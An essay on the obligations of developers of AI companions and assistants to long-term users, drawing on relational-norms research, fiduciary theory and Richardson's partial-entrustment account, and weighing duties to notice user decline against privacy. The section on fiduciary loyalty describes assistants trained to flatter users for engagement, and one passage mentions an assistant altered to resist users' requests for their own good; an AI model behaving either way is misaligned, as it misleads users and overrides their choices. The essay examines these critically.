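People judge a chatbot's reply partly by the role the chatbot is playing. Suppose a user writes that she is lonely and depressed and has nobody to talk to, and the chatbot replies that it can't discuss her personal life and suggests she look for support elsewhere. Earp and colleagues point out that this reply would seem badly wrong from a mental health screener in a wellness app. From a maths tutor or a financial adviser, it could be a sensible limit, although the user might still find it frustrating.

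Earp and colleagues explain such judgments with a model of four functions that relationships can serve. These are care (meeting someone's needs without expecting a particular benefit in return), transaction (keeping track of what each person gives and gets), hierarchy (one person having authority over another) and mating. Each kind of relationship combines these functions differently, and people may expect one function to be absent as firmly as they expect another to be present. For example, a parent who fails to feed a hungry child does something terrible, but a restaurant owner who doesn't feed someone who can't pay may do nothing wrong.

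There is good evidence that people think this way about each other. Reinecke, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms*, describe earlier work with a representative sample of Americans. Participants expected siblings to show a lot of care and little transaction or hierarchy, with a strong rule against mating. Such profiles were better than genetic relatedness, closeness or interdependence at predicting how other people would judge particular acts. For instance, ignoring someone's emotional needs seemed worse between friends, and refusing a reasonable order seemed worse at work. These results concern relationships between humans. Reinecke and colleagues proposed similar studies of AI in various roles because people might not have the same expectations of something without needs.

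The model implies that an AI tutor and an AI companion should respond differently when a user confides the same thing. A tutor has some authority and should show some care, so it might respond kindly to a pupil's bad news, suggest whom to talk to and return to the lesson. A companion that changed the subject in the same way would fail at its purpose. Earp and colleagues would let an AI tutor give limited emotional support but would stop it from becoming a friend, especially to a child. They also ask whether a caring assistant should ever overrule its user. One of their suggestions is that competent users could agree to this in advance, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast.

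Yet the model describes what people expect, and Earp and colleagues say plainly that it doesn't show those expectations are right. People may expect more of a friend, but concluding that a product ought to do more requires a further premise, perhaps that a company that sells something as a friend has invited people to treat it as one. General assistants are also hard to assign to a single role. The woman who wanted a resignation letter was using hers as a secretary, but another user may treat the same product as a secretary in the morning and a confidant at night. Earp and colleagues suggest that developers state which roles an assistant is meant to fill, have it repeat its limits when users go beyond them, and occasionally survey users to learn what role they think it fills.

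The role also does little to explain why obligations might change over time. The woman's companion was a "friend" from the moment she picked the word from a menu, so if only the role mattered, it should treat her much the same on the first day as in the tenth week. If ten weeks make a difference, it must be because of something that has built up over those weeks.

### Dependence without commitment

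Dependence is one thing that builds up over an ongoing relationship. Manzini and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, set out minimum requirements for any relationship between a user and an assistant, including one that began as help with coding, but do not try to define a good relationship. They take four values from writing about human relationships (benefit, flourishing, autonomy and care) and pair each with a way a relationship with an assistant can go wrong.

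The most obvious risk is direct emotional or physical harm, which goes against the value of benefit. In 2023 a New Zealand supermarket's meal planner recommended a recipe that would have produced chlorine gas. A long relationship can make bad advice more dangerous, because people are more willing to follow a suggestion from what feels like a trusted friend.

An assistant can also hold back a user's personal growth. One Replika user complained that "people come with baggage, attitude, ego" and was glad that a robot did not. Someone who gets used to a companion that always agrees may lose the habit of questioning herself, and perhaps her patience with other people. Manzini and colleagues worry that developers who measure only what users like today will build nothing that could help those users improve themselves, though they don't think everyone must use an assistant for that.

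Emotional dependence threatens autonomy. If a user would find it very painful to give up an assistant, whoever controls the assistant can exploit that attachment to influence what she believes, buys or discloses. Manzini and colleagues therefore oppose designing assistants to create such dependence, for example by having an assistant tell users that it missed them. They suggest that developers learn from therapists, who are friendly but keep some distance.

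The remaining risk bears most directly on what a developer owes over time. Manzini and colleagues describe a visually impaired man who decides not to register for a programme that would help him get around the city, because his assistant already does this and he assumes it will continue to. The developer then drops the feature. The man may have no emotional attachment to the assistant, but he gave up another source of help because of it, and nobody had committed to keeping the feature. The developer failed to show care, in the sense of a readiness to meet another's needs.

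Joan had much the same duty not to let Ruth go on counting on her after privately deciding to leave. The argument requires only that the developer could foresee people coming to depend on the product and had the power to withdraw it. It holds even if the assistant feels and owes nothing.

Manzini and colleagues conclude that developers who end a service should at least take steps to limit the harm. They also conclude that developers should learn from users what those users need, and should either bring in the relevant experts or not try to meet needs they don't understand. Doctors and therapists have duties of care because their patients are vulnerable. Manzini and colleagues think the same reasoning plausibly applies to developers once people depend on assistants for things they can't easily live without, though they don't claim that the duties themselves apply unchanged.

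They do not say how much commitment would be adequate. The man may need help getting across the city for another forty years, and no company can promise to provide it for that long. Fair warning and help in finding a replacement seem a reasonable minimum. It is harder to say whether that would be enough for someone who has lost a companion rather than a navigation aid, since the replacement would not be the same companion.

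### A relationship that someone else can rewrite

Benjamin Lange, a philosopher in Munich and a co-author of Earp's paper, thinks the developer's power affects more than the user's security. He argued in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (March 2026) that it leaves the expectations of friendship with nothing to support them. He gives three conditions that he thinks a relationship must meet before people can properly expect commitment from each other, confide in each other and make up after a quarrel. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient for a good relationship.

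He calls the first of these independence, meaning that each person's contributions have to come from within the relationship and not from an outsider's specifications. Joan's parents and her town shaped her, but what she says to Ruth over lunch is her own. A companion's replies vary from day to day, and users can shape them, but only within limits on tone, content and style that the developer sets and can change.

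Non-control requires that no outsider have the power to decide or change at will how either party behaves towards the other. Joan's employer can spoil her Thursdays, and a therapist might change her outlook, but neither can rewrite her personality, and she can resist both. A developer can decide how a companion is disposed to respond, change this without resistance, and shut the companion down. Lange calls this combination of powers constitutive control, and he thinks nobody has it over anyone in an ordinary human relationship.

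The non-substitutability condition requires that no outsider can replace one of the parties while the relationship formally continues. When a doctor retires, her patient begins a new relationship with the next doctor, but when a developer puts a new model behind a companion, the new model takes over the name and chat history and resumes the conversation. Persistent memory makes the replacement easier to miss because the record continues even though, on Lange's view, the participant may not.

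Lange uses the example of a barista to argue that these conditions do not rule out many good human relationships. Her manager sets her hours, menu and uniform but does not determine how she chats with a regular customer. Earp and colleagues offer a closer comparison, in which parents hire a nanny, set her duties and can dismiss her, yet she and the child have a real relationship. Lange replies that the parents can ask her to be stricter about bedtime but cannot change her temperament, so if they dislike it, they have to find another nanny. Earp and colleagues also note a difference between parents and developers. Decent parents who had to let a nanny go would prepare the child for it, because they care about the child. A developer has no such built-in concern for its users, and looking after them may or may not be profitable.

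Lange objects to products that cultivate the expectations of a personal relationship, through long two-way conversation, while the developer keeps the power to rewrite the companion from outside. This is the "unilateral relationship revision power" of his title. The user can't hold the developer to account within the conversation because the developer isn't in it. Lange does not object to the control by itself, since he accepts that novelists have complete control over their characters too, and that readers grow attached to those characters without being wronged. He thinks designing such a product is wrong *pro tanto*, meaning there is a serious reason against it that other reasons could outweigh.

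He argues for this by analogy with a financial adviser who wins a client's trust over several months and learns about her fears and her family. The adviser can't then excuse himself by saying that he never formally promised her anything. Suppose his firm wrote the scripts, scheduled the follow-up calls and taught him how to create intimacy. The firm set out to make her rely on him and profits from that reliance, so it has obligations to her, whatever the adviser may owe. The same applies to a developer. Its obligation comes from the assistant's design, so the sceptic's doubts about the assistant don't affect it.

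In the second step, the firm gives fair notice of changes, compensates clients properly and keeps every contract. Lange thinks the firm still does something wrong if it keeps inviting clients to expect a personal continuity that its arrangements can't guarantee. This step is less convincing, because hospitals and schools invite people to trust particular nurses and teachers and then move them around, and most people think notice and a good handover are enough. Lange can reply that AI companions invite users to expect friendship, not just a service. That seems true of a product that offers "friend" as a menu option, but much less obviously true of an assistant that is friendly while helping with spreadsheets.

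He also does not think that telling users the truth would solve the problem. In the play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, Cyrano hides under a balcony and feeds Christian the words that win Roxane. Even if Roxane had known, she could not have held Christian to words that weren't his, and she would still not have been speaking to Cyrano when she spoke to Christian. Likewise, a user who knows that her companion is a company's software will still come to expect constancy from it if it remembers and asks about what she told it, because developers design companions to have that effect.

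Lange draws three consequences, one of which he calls normative hollowing, where a conversation invites commitment but nobody in it is committed. If Joan heard about Ruth's divorce, rang every few days and then abruptly lost interest, Ruth could complain to Joan, because Joan had made a commitment by ringing. But when an AI companion asks after a user's troubles for weeks and stops after an update, nobody in the conversation has broken a commitment.

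In displaced vulnerability, the user makes herself vulnerable to one party while another controls what happens as a result. Ruth's confidences are fairly safe with Joan, partly because Joan has confided in Ruth and will have to face her next Thursday. A developer has confided nothing in the user and never has to face her. Lange adds that patients are usually ill before they meet their doctor, whereas a companion's developer has helped to create the vulnerability it then controls. He thinks this gives the developer heavier duties than a doctor has.

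Structural irreconcilability concerns what happens after someone is hurt. Joan could apologise for betraying a secret, or refuse to, and Ruth could forgive her. When an update changes a companion, nobody in the conversation can apologise or refuse to. The company can apologise, but only to the user as a customer. If it reverses the update, it is using the same power it used to make the change.

None of these consequences depends on what a companion feels, so a better imitation of care would not remove them. They would not arise with a companion that the user ran on her own computer and controlled herself, because no outsider could rewrite it. Lange thinks the same objection applies, with less force, to a general assistant when its developer can foresee that people will use it as a companion and lets them. The developer should either have the assistant draw back from such use or accept the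 obligations that come with it. At a minimum, he argues, no company should let its product say "I'll always be here for you" unless it is willing to honor that promise.

### The developer as fiduciary

The law already treats companies in some lines of business as fiduciaries. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, has discretionary power over another person's important interests and must use it for that person's benefit. In a second paper, *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (August 2026), Lange argued that developers of assistants are fiduciaries to their long-term users.

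Three features of the relationship support the claim. Developers have discretionary control over how the assistant behaves, what it remembers and when it intervenes, and these choices affect a user's mental health, judgment, time and attention. Users are vulnerable to these choices because they can't inspect the training or check whose interests it served, and being free to leave doesn't protect them from harm they haven't noticed. Users also come to rely on the developer as they share confidences, adjust settings, form habits and sometimes grow fond of the assistant.

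These features aren't enough, as Lange recognises, because employers have discretion over important interests of their employees without being their fiduciaries. The developer must also have undertaken, openly or by implication, to act in the user's interest, and the user must reasonably rely on that undertaking. Some people become fiduciaries by taking up a recognised position such as trustee, but Lange puts developers among those who become fiduciaries because of how a relationship develops.

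Lange argues that the developer gives an undertaking to the user through the companion's design. By building a product that presents itself as attentive, constant and concerned for the user, the developer asks her to rely on it. He is answering the sceptic's objection that a companion's warm words are generated text, and so not an undertaking by anyone. He adds that fiduciary law typically treats undertakings made by conduct as binding even when a contract disclaims them.

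The answer works well for products whose whole purpose is support or advice, but it may be too broad for others. A hotel that trains its staff to be attentive and to remember what guests like for breakfast doesn't become their trustee. If warmth and a good memory were enough, many businesses would be fiduciaries. A fiduciary has to undertake to act for the user in something that matters to her, and the evidence of that will vary by product.

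Lange offers three factors for judging how strong an undertaking is:

- the purpose of the system, since one built for companionship or sensitive advice asks for more reliance than a tool for a single task
- the depth of disclosure and personalisation that it invites
- how long, and how continuously, the developer means people to use it

The last two factors directly involve persistent memory. A user can still confide in an assistant that keeps no memories, but such an assistant doesn't invite the user to build on that confidence over months. In Lange's view, a general assistant meets all three factors if someone has used it for months, set it up to her liking and entrusted it with personal matters. A companion developer has the same duties as the developer of such an assistant, but must do more to fulfill them.

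Lange also holds that a developer either is or isn't a fiduciary, and that the undertaking determines which. As with Jeske's all-or-nothing account of friendship, the difficulty is that reliance grows gradually, and Lange doesn't say in which of the ten weeks the woman's developer would become a fiduciary. But he places the threshold earlier than most people would expect, so a developer might reasonably act as if it were already a fiduciary whenever its assistant has long-term memory.

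A fiduciary has duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candour. Care includes a duty to know, and good faith and candour apply especially when a developer changes its product. Loyalty forbids a developer from putting its own interests, or anyone else's, ahead of the user's when it decides how the assistant will treat her. The developer may still make a profit, but it must not, for example, make a companion more flattering because flattered users renew their subscriptions.

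This duty is unusually strict because a developer can breach it without harming anyone. A trustee who invests the trust's money in a venture she personally profits from has done wrong even if the venture succeeds, because the beneficiary was entitled to judgment that her own interests hadn't compromised. By the same reasoning, a user whose assistant gave her excellent advice could still have a complaint about how the developer trained it.

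Whether a developer has a conflict of interest depends largely on what it measures. Signals that track whether users benefit create no conflict. Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect guide to users' interests, so relying on them is at first a question of competence. It becomes disloyal if the developer knows that the ratings mislead and doesn't fix the problem because doing so would reduce engagement. Engagement metrics tied to retention or revenue create a conflict of interest outright. Sycophancy can come from any of these sources. Human raters tend to reward agreement, so even a developer with no commercial motive can train a model to flatter.

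A fiduciary must eliminate a conflict of interest if it can. If it can't, it must keep the conflict from influencing its judgment, and if that is impossible too, it must stop the activity. Lange recommends that developers separate the staff responsible for engagement from those who design how the assistant treats users, submit training and evaluation to independent review, record the reasons for each decision, and name who is accountable. He is not sure that these steps will be enough. A financial adviser's commission is separate from her advice, so someone can compare the two. When a developer trains a model towards engagement, the commercial interest helps produce the advice and is hard to separate from it with present methods. Where the two can't be separated, the duty would require the developer to stop using measures of engagement to shape its assistant.

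### Whether the fiduciary model suits a technology company

The idea of treating technology companies as fiduciaries is older than AI companions. The law professor Jack Balkin proposed that companies such as Facebook and Google should owe their users duties like those of doctors and lawyers, and more than a dozen US senators backed a bill to impose similar duties. The best-known case against the idea is Khan and Pozen's *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), which uses Facebook as its main example.

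Khan and Pozen objected first that the directors of a company like Facebook already owe fiduciary duties to its shareholders. What is good for users will often be bad for shareholders, and a company whose only paying customers are advertisers has little reason to put users first. They also thought the comparison with professionals was poor. A doctor needs to know a patient's symptoms to provide treatment, and she applies expert judgment to the particular case. Facebook provides access to a network and has chosen to require personal data in exchange. A lawyer's clients generally understand and accept the main terms of the relationship, but in surveys Khan and Pozen cited, over two-thirds of Facebook's users didn't know that it classified their interests and traits.

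AI assistants fit the professional model better than Facebook did. They give individual answers to individual questions, often about health, money or a marriage, and some of what they remember is needed to answer well. Many companion users pay for the product, so the company has at least one reason to please them that Facebook lacked. But a subscription business earns more the longer people stay, including people who would be better off leaving. Users of assistants probably understand the terms no better than Facebook's users did, since they can't see how a developer trained the model or what it was trying to maximise.

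The problem of divided loyalties may be less serious than Khan and Pozen supposed. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2020) replies that they misdescribed corporate law and overlooked how well fiduciary law has adapted to other businesses, such as asset management. Asset managers have owners who want profits and clients who want low fees, and the law still requires them to be loyal to the clients. If divided loyalties made the fiduciary model unworkable, much of financial regulation would be unworkable too. This answers the claim that a company with shareholders can't have such duties, but it doesn't show that a regulator could enforce them against a company whose conflict of interest lies somewhere inside a training process.

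Lange replies by claiming less than Balkin did. He applies the model only to extended use of assistants that a company hosts and controls, and he uses it to work out how developers should organise themselves, not to give each user a right to sue. This avoids much of the criticism, but the duties he proposes depend for now on developers' willingness to adopt them.

Khan and Pozen's deepest worry also applies to the narrower claim. They thought that much of the harm came from Facebook's business model and market dominance, and that calling the company a loyal caretaker would make people complacent about both. A companion developer could likewise set up a review board, call itself a fiduciary and keep making money from lonely people's attachment. Lange offers his account as a complement to regulation and competition policy, and he warns that developers may cite measures like the ones he recommends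 as proof of compliance while leaving the conflict of interest in place.

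## Noticing decline, and whether a system without memory owes less

Whether a system that forgets owes less depends on whether memory only supplies information, like the drinker's knowledge of the poisoned glass, or helps to create a relationship with duties of its own. (What an assistant "should" do means here what its developer ought to have it do.)

If memory only supplies information, it matters the way being nearby matters. Someone on a riverbank has to help a drowning swimmer because he can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a person further off who could save the swimmer by pressing a button would have the same duty. On this view, an assistant that forgets has the same duty to help, but it doesn't know that help is needed. In week ten, the woman's assistant without memory is like a customer at the far end of the bar who never saw anyone touch the glass. If she pasted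 all her old conversations into it, it should respond just as the companion should.

If the relationship creates the duty, pasting in the conversations would not be enough. Both accounts can also be true at once. In the encyclopedia's example, Peter and Paul each have a reason to buy Mary dinner because she would enjoy it. Peter has a further reason because he is her friend, and Paul would not acquire that reason by taking Peter's place.

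The poison case is a poor guide to decline, however, because the drinker knows what is in the glass, the danger is minutes away, and he can give a warning in one sentence. *A Just Standard* (2021), a paper about unexpected findings in brain scans, accepts a strong case for a duty of rescue when the diagnosis and the options are clear, but points out that they often aren't. The woman's four remarks are not clear at all. A stranger who overheard them on four different trains would probably have no duty to say anything. If Joan owes Ruth more than a stranger would, the reason must be something other than a duty of rescue.

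### Permission to enter someone's private life

Medical researchers studying malaria may discover that a participant has a different parasite. They are not his doctors, and the study doesn't require them to treat him, yet most researchers seem to feel that they owe him something. In 2004, Leah Belsky and Henry Richardson proposed an explanation they called partial entrustment. They argued that someone who accepts permission to enter part of another person's private life takes on a limited duty to care for the needs she finds there.

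Richardson (2008), in *Incidental Findings and Ancillary-Care Obligations*, explains the idea with a lawyer called Marvin. A passenger on a plane tells Marvin about a lawsuit he plans to bring. Marvin can tell that the claim will lapse unless the man files within three days, but he is tired, so he says nothing and goes to sleep. In another version, the stranger tells the same story in Marvin's office as a possible client, and Marvin, who doesn't want the case, again keeps quiet about the deadline. Richardson thinks Marvin has a special obligation to mention the deadline in the office but not on the plane. Marvin hears something private in both places, but he has agreed to hear it only in the office, as a professional who knows how to deal with such things.

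Marvin and the stranger have met once, for a few minutes. If Richardson is right, a special obligation can arise without any shared history, so forgetting alone would not free a system from one.

Researchers agree to receive private information whenever they ask for consent. Richardson stresses that informed consent is a permission, since touching people, taking their blood and recording their medical histories would otherwise be wrong. It is also a protection against trickery and abuse, which is how people usually think of it. He later compared the permission with borrowing a car. The owner allows the borrower to drive it, and the borrower acquires some responsibility for looking after it, though nobody could say exactly how much. Richardson calls such a duty a moral entanglement and describes it as the opposite of a promise, because people take it on unintentionally, without deciding beforehand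 what they will owe.

The best-known illustration comes from his 2012 book *Moral Entanglements*, as retold in a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. You offer to carry bags for an old man at a grocery store who can't manage them himself. He accepts and invites you up to his apartment, where you find squalor. You can't simply put down the bags and leave. You did nothing wrong by going in, and you offered only to carry the groceries, but he let you see how he lives. If you had only passed him in the street, you wouldn't have known how he lives or had his permission to know.

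Richardson's claim is about how it is appropriate to treat people who accept such permissions, so nobody in these cases has to believe that an entrustment has taken place. He also argues that participants can't waive the resulting care in advance, because researchers know much better than they do what a study might turn up. Participants can still refuse the care when someone offers it. If the same holds for AI products, terms of service that say a companion is for entertainment only would not release its developer from providing that care, although a user could still tell the companion to drop the subject.

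### How far the duty reaches and how strong it is

A claim has to pass two tests. One is scope, which requires that the need came to light through something the researchers needed permission to do. Richardson ties scope to the study's procedures and not to parts of the body, so a participant in an ear-infection study doesn't hand over responsibility for his ears, nose and throat. The wording of the consent form doesn't settle scope either. Some scans of the colon also capture the whole lower torso. If the form mentions only the colon and the person reading the scan sees a large tumour elsewhere, the tumour is still within scope, because the researchers needed permission to look there.

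Richardson's test of strength has five factors: vulnerability (how much difference care would make to the participant), dependence (how far she relies on these researchers to get it), engagement (how intense and long-lasting their dealings are), gratitude (whether they owe her thanks for risk or discomfort), and how much helping would burden the study. Worms in children are an easy case, since the pills are cheap and work well. A harder case comes from Benin, where a team testing a vaginal microbicide found that one participant had an ectopic pregnancy and needed surgery that was not available locally. The team decided to pay for it at another clinic. Richardson admires that kind of commitment but doubts that the team had a duty to do this, because the nearest suitable hospital was in a neighbouring country's capital.

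What the duty requires also depends on the person's other resources. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews imagines a brain scan that shows something odd in a well-educated volunteer who has insurance and a supportive family. Researchers might owe her only advice to see a neurologist. Most of what an assistant could do for the woman in the ten-week example is similarly modest.

### Whether permission or closeness does the work

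Simkulet, in a 2013 review of *Moral Entanglements*, argues that a duty to help comes from knowledge, not permission. Suppose a careless researcher leaves his findings on your desk, and you learn from them that a stranger has a treatable infection. You would surely have to tell someone, though the stranger never gave you permission to see his medical information. Simkulet concludes that a general principle of rescue already covers this duty.

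He seems right about serious infections that are cheap to treat. But Richardson's view is better supported by the case of a neurologist who thinks the man beside her at a bus stop may have early Parkinson's disease. Many people would hesitate to say that she must speak, and some would call it an abuse of her position. If she saw the same signs while examining him for a study, she would have to say something, even though she would know no more than she did at the bus stop. So permission may add little to the duty to speak when the danger is plain, but a good deal when the signs are uncertain and speaking up would be intrusive, as with the woman's sleep and missed dinners.

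Other critics think the test of scope leaves too much out. *Engaging with research ethics in central Francophone Africa* (Tshikala, Mupenda and colleagues, 2012) describes a workshop in Kinshasa where about thirty researchers, clinicians and ethicists worked through the theory. One case came from a study of HIV transmission. A woman without HIV told the researchers that her husband, who had it, beat her when she refused unprotected sex, and that she couldn't leave because he paid for food and school fees. The participants could not tell from the theory whether her need for support fell within the researchers' responsibilities. They also thought it would be unacceptable to offer nothing for a serious but less urgent need when a referral or basic information would take few resources.

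The workshop also disliked the weight given to engagement. People in short studies can be as ill as people in long ones, and caring less about them seemed too much like caring less about people who live far away. This criticism matters for systems without memory, because every conversation with one resembles a short study.

Two rival accounts give researchers broader duties. Nate Olson bases those duties on the whole relationship, including how long and how closely researchers have worked with a participant, so a need can count even if no study procedure revealed it. Under the whole-person model, researchers should respond to the participant as a person with a life, not just as a source of data. Both accounts fit the HIV case better, but they are harder to limit. A developer whose users discuss everything with its assistant would have trouble saying what lay outside its responsibility.

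Metz (2017), in *Ancillary care obligations in light of an African bioethic*, thinks Richardson relies on closeness without admitting it. Richardson officially bases a researcher's duty to help participants on protecting their autonomy after they have given up some privacy. But Richardson also says that warning someone about a sensitive matter makes the relationship more intimate, and that this intimacy is why the researcher must go on to help. Metz objects that a researcher who has to warn a participant already has to offer help, before the warning has deepened the relationship. He would rather base the duty on relationships in which people share a way of life and care about each other's good. The closer people are in these ways, the more they owe each other, but even a slight tie creates some obligation. He thinks he would owe a little help to the crossing guard at his son's school, with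 whom he has only exchanged nods and smiles.

Metz's theory explains better than Richardson's why ten weeks should matter more than one evening, but it is much harder to apply to software because it requires two parties who can think of themselves as "we". Metz allows that the ties nurses and fieldworkers form can count as ties of the investigators who direct them. However, a companion without feelings probably can't form such ties, so there may be none to attribute to the company. Partial entrustment avoids this problem because a company can accept a permission without feeling anything.

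### The woman's three products

Richardson's papers on the theory are about medical research, so applying it to AI assistants goes beyond what he defends there. It means asking who accepted a permission, what that permission revealed, and how strong the resulting claim is.

The assistant without memory was helping with a spreadsheet when she mentioned, without being asked, that she had been awake until three. In that respect the developer resembles Marvin on the plane, but the developer built a text box and invited people to type whatever they liked into it. The case therefore falls somewhere between the plane and the office. A competent response would be a sentence of concern, perhaps with an offer to talk about her sleep once the spreadsheet works, and it would take almost no effort. By week ten the assistant no longer has the remark, so it has learned nothing that could call for more.

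An assistant that saves facts needs a further permission, since keeping a note about someone's private life is more intrusive than answering a question. The developer's responsibility depends on the permission it needed for what it actually does, however narrowly or broadly it asked. Richardson distinguishes information that lies unread in a computer's record of a scan from information that someone has found. A stored note reading "sleeps poorly" is like the unread part of the scan. If a search places the note next to the request for a letter, it is more like a tumour someone has seen on the screen, and the assistant's reply should take it into account.

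The theory also applies to a user who copies a summary from one assistant into another. Richardson and Cho (2012) argue that scientists who study stored samples take on responsibility to the donors along with permission to use the samples. This responsibility is usually weaker, they argue, because these scientists have had no dealings with the donors and would find it harder to reach them. If a user pasted a summary of a year's confidences into Gemini, Google would therefore owe her more than it owes a stranger. It would probably owe her less than the first company did, at least until she had used Gemini for some time.

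With the companion, the woman's situation is like the one in Marvin's office. The developer sells the companion as a friend and designs it to ask about her life, so conversation is the equivalent of the procedure, and her sleep, meals and friends all fall within scope. The strength of her claim is less certain. How much she would gain from a response depends on her, whichever product she uses. Her dependence could be high if she tells nobody else, or low if she has a sister who rings every evening. Ten weeks of conversation count as engagement. She has undergone no risk or pain for the company's benefit, so gratitude adds little to her claim. Asking her how she has been takes almost no effort, while having trained staff follow up on every worrying user could be expensive. On balance, the companion should ask how she has been. It should also write the letter she wanted, since she may be leaving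 a bad job for good reasons.

But this assumes that the four remarks are already together in one place, and Richardson denies that researchers must search for problems. They need not, for example, have a specialist check every brain scan for disease. The duty to help partly makes up for the privacy that participants gave up, and searching would take away more of that privacy. By the same reasoning, a developer would have no duty to build software that searches old conversations for signs of decline.

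Joan remembers last month's uneaten lunch when she sees today's, without searching for anything or deciding to watch her friend. An AI companion makes that connection only if someone designs it to, and then it starts to look like monitoring. The contrast weakens once a developer already runs software over a user's whole history to build a profile of her. If the developer has used that process to learn that she likes short emails and is thinking of moving, the same process also produces evidence that she sleeps and eats less than she did. The developer can hardly say that noticing would require a new intrusion when it has already made that intrusion for another purpose.

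### The duty to know

Lange goes further than Richardson and holds that developers must look for signs of decline. They disagree because they differ on how much users entrust to developers. *The clinical investigator-subject relationship* (2009) contrasts partial entrustment with the fiduciary view, on which entrustment is complete. Lange treats developers as fiduciaries, whose duty of care includes staying informed enough to know when they need to act.

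The harms Lange has in mind build up slowly. A user prone to delusions may lose touch with reality over weeks in which the assistant keeps confirming what she believes. An isolated user may come to depend on the assistant and neglect other people. Someone who hears nothing but approval may end up with a distorted picture of herself. Each conversation can seem helpful, and a user who reads her conversations one at a time has little chance of noticing the drift. A developer with data on many users over many months could notice it if it looked.

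Lange concludes that a developer able to detect such a pattern breaches its duty by failing to do so, even if no one could have prevented the harm or the developer's decisions turned out well. This standard would be harsh among friends. If Joan had a busy spring and missed Ruth's weight loss, and Ruth turned out to be on a sensible diet, few people would say that Joan had wronged her. The standard is more natural for professionals. A pilot who skips the pre-flight checks, for example, has failed her passengers even if the plane lands safely.

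The duty covers only what a developer can reasonably be expected to find out, so a developer could argue that monitoring would cost too much. Lange wants reviewers with no commercial tie to the developer to examine its monitoring and cost estimates, and to be free to publish what they find, so that the developer does not judge its own claim. Participants in the Kinshasa workshop had a similar worry about research sponsors, who most often cite cost when they decline to provide care. They generally thought it reasonable for a study to spend 5 to 10 per cent of its budget on foreseeable health needs. They also wanted a committee to share in the decisions, so that researchers would not make them alone, case by case.

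Lange asks developers to study whole populations of users for signs of harm, to set thresholds that catch gradual drift as well as sudden crises, and to write down in advance who will do what when a worrying pattern appears. Developers can do part of this without identifying the woman. For example, a developer might learn that users who talk to a companion late at night for two months tend to see less of their friends, and change the product for everyone.

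### Privacy as a reason and as an excuse

A developer could avoid all this by designing a system in which nobody can see a decline. It might delete conversations at once, encrypt them so that only the user can read them, or keep health information out of memory. According to Lange, such a design legitimately limits what care requires if the developer chose it to protect privacy, but the developer has evaded its duty if it chose the design to avoid learning what it had a duty to know.

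Richardson reaches nearly the same conclusion, though his theory includes no duty to look. He imagines researchers who rewrite their scanning software so that it displays only the colon. He sees nothing wrong with this if it helps the person reading the scans concentrate, and it would reduce what the researchers owe. Doing it solely to escape responsibility would be like getting drunk at the beach to avoid having to rescue anyone. Richardson calls that mean-spirited, which criticizes the researchers' character, while Lange calls the developer's version a breach of duty to its users. The difference depends on what responsibilities people have taken on. A lifeguard may not spend the afternoon drinking, even for innocent reasons, though an ordinary bather may. A company that sells a friend who "shows up when it counts" has put itself closer to the lifeguard's position than a company that sells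 a translation tool.

Simkulet objects that any theory with a narrow scope rewards wilful ignorance, because researchers can reduce their duties by studying less. The test of reasons is supposed to prevent this, but people can easily make their reasons sound better than they are. Lange relies on written records that outsiders can review, but a company can write its records with the reviewers in mind. The company's other conduct may be better evidence of its reasons. A developer that refuses on privacy grounds to check whether users are getting worse, but analyses the same conversations to predict who will cancel a subscription, is not refusing because of privacy. The privacy claim is believable if the developer can't read the conversations for any purpose, including its own profit.

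By that standard, an assistant without memory owes nothing for the decline it failed to see if its company keeps no transcripts either. But if the company keeps ten weeks of transcripts that the assistant never sees, the duty to know still applies to the company, even with the assistant's memory switched off.

### Watching as a form of power

A user might reply that she would rather not be observed. Lange concedes that the duty to know gives the developer power over her, since a company must observe her more closely to detect what she can't see herself. He accepts that care has to be weighed against privacy, encryption and consent, but leaves open how.

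The observation is one-sided, unlike Joan's. Ruth can see Joan looking at her plate, can tell her to mind her own business, and knows enough about Joan's life to ask a few questions back. The woman can't see who or what is assessing her conversations. Even Richardson, whom Metz quotes on this point, thinks another person's gaze can inhibit someone dealing with a sensitive matter. Some people confide in software because they think no one is watching, and they may stop if they learn it is tracking their mood. A record of who is lonely or sleeping badly would also be valuable to anyone with something to sell, including the developer.

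A system that watches for decline will also make mistakes. Suppose one user in a hundred is in serious decline, and a detector catches nine in ten of them but also flags one in twenty of everyone else. Among 10,000 users, it would correctly flag 90 people and wrongly flag 495, so about five in six of those flagged would be fine. These figures are invented, but research scans raise the same problem, and Richardson warns that false alarms from them can wreak havoc in people's lives. The harm depends on the response to a flag. Some of the 495 would find it tiresome if the companion asked whether they had been sleeping, but the company would do them real harm if it called their relatives.

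Someone also has to decide what counts as decline, and the woman's remarks could have an innocent explanation. Lange recognises that the developer is making a judgment when it distinguishes a user who can't see her own state from one who simply wants something else, and he would open that judgment to independent review. His duty of good faith also bars a developer from remaking an assistant around its own view of what is good for people who signed up for something different, even if that view is correct. He gives the example of a developer that alters its assistant to resist users' requests more often, for their own good. The same complaint would apply to a general assistant that suddenly began asking users about their sleep, unless they could turn the questions off.

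These objections are strong against a company that secretly watches individuals and acts on what it sees. They are much weaker against a study of aggregate data that leads to a safer product, and fairly weak against a companion that responds to what the user has told it and agreed it may keep. With such a companion, nobody learns anything new about her, and she can see the question and decline to answer it. The developer could ask early on whether she would like the companion to speak up if she seems to be getting worse. Many users might say yes, and those who said no would at least know not to expect it. If her life is in danger, the duty of rescue applies whatever she chose, and in some places the law may also require a warning.

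The developer has to be honest about what a setting of this kind turns off. If the woman turns off memory, she withdraws the permission, and the developer becomes less responsible for later conversations. If she turns off only the questions while the company keeps storing and using everything she says, Richardson's argument against advance waivers applies, because the company knows what it may find and she doesn't.

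### What one conversation requires

Within a single conversation, a system without memory has everything the user has said, and it should respond to that as well as any other system would. If the woman mentioned the sleepless nights, the dinners, the friends and the resignation in one evening, the assistant should respond to the whole pattern rather than to each remark separately. If she asked about a lawsuit with three days left to file, it should mention the deadline, as Marvin should have done in his office.

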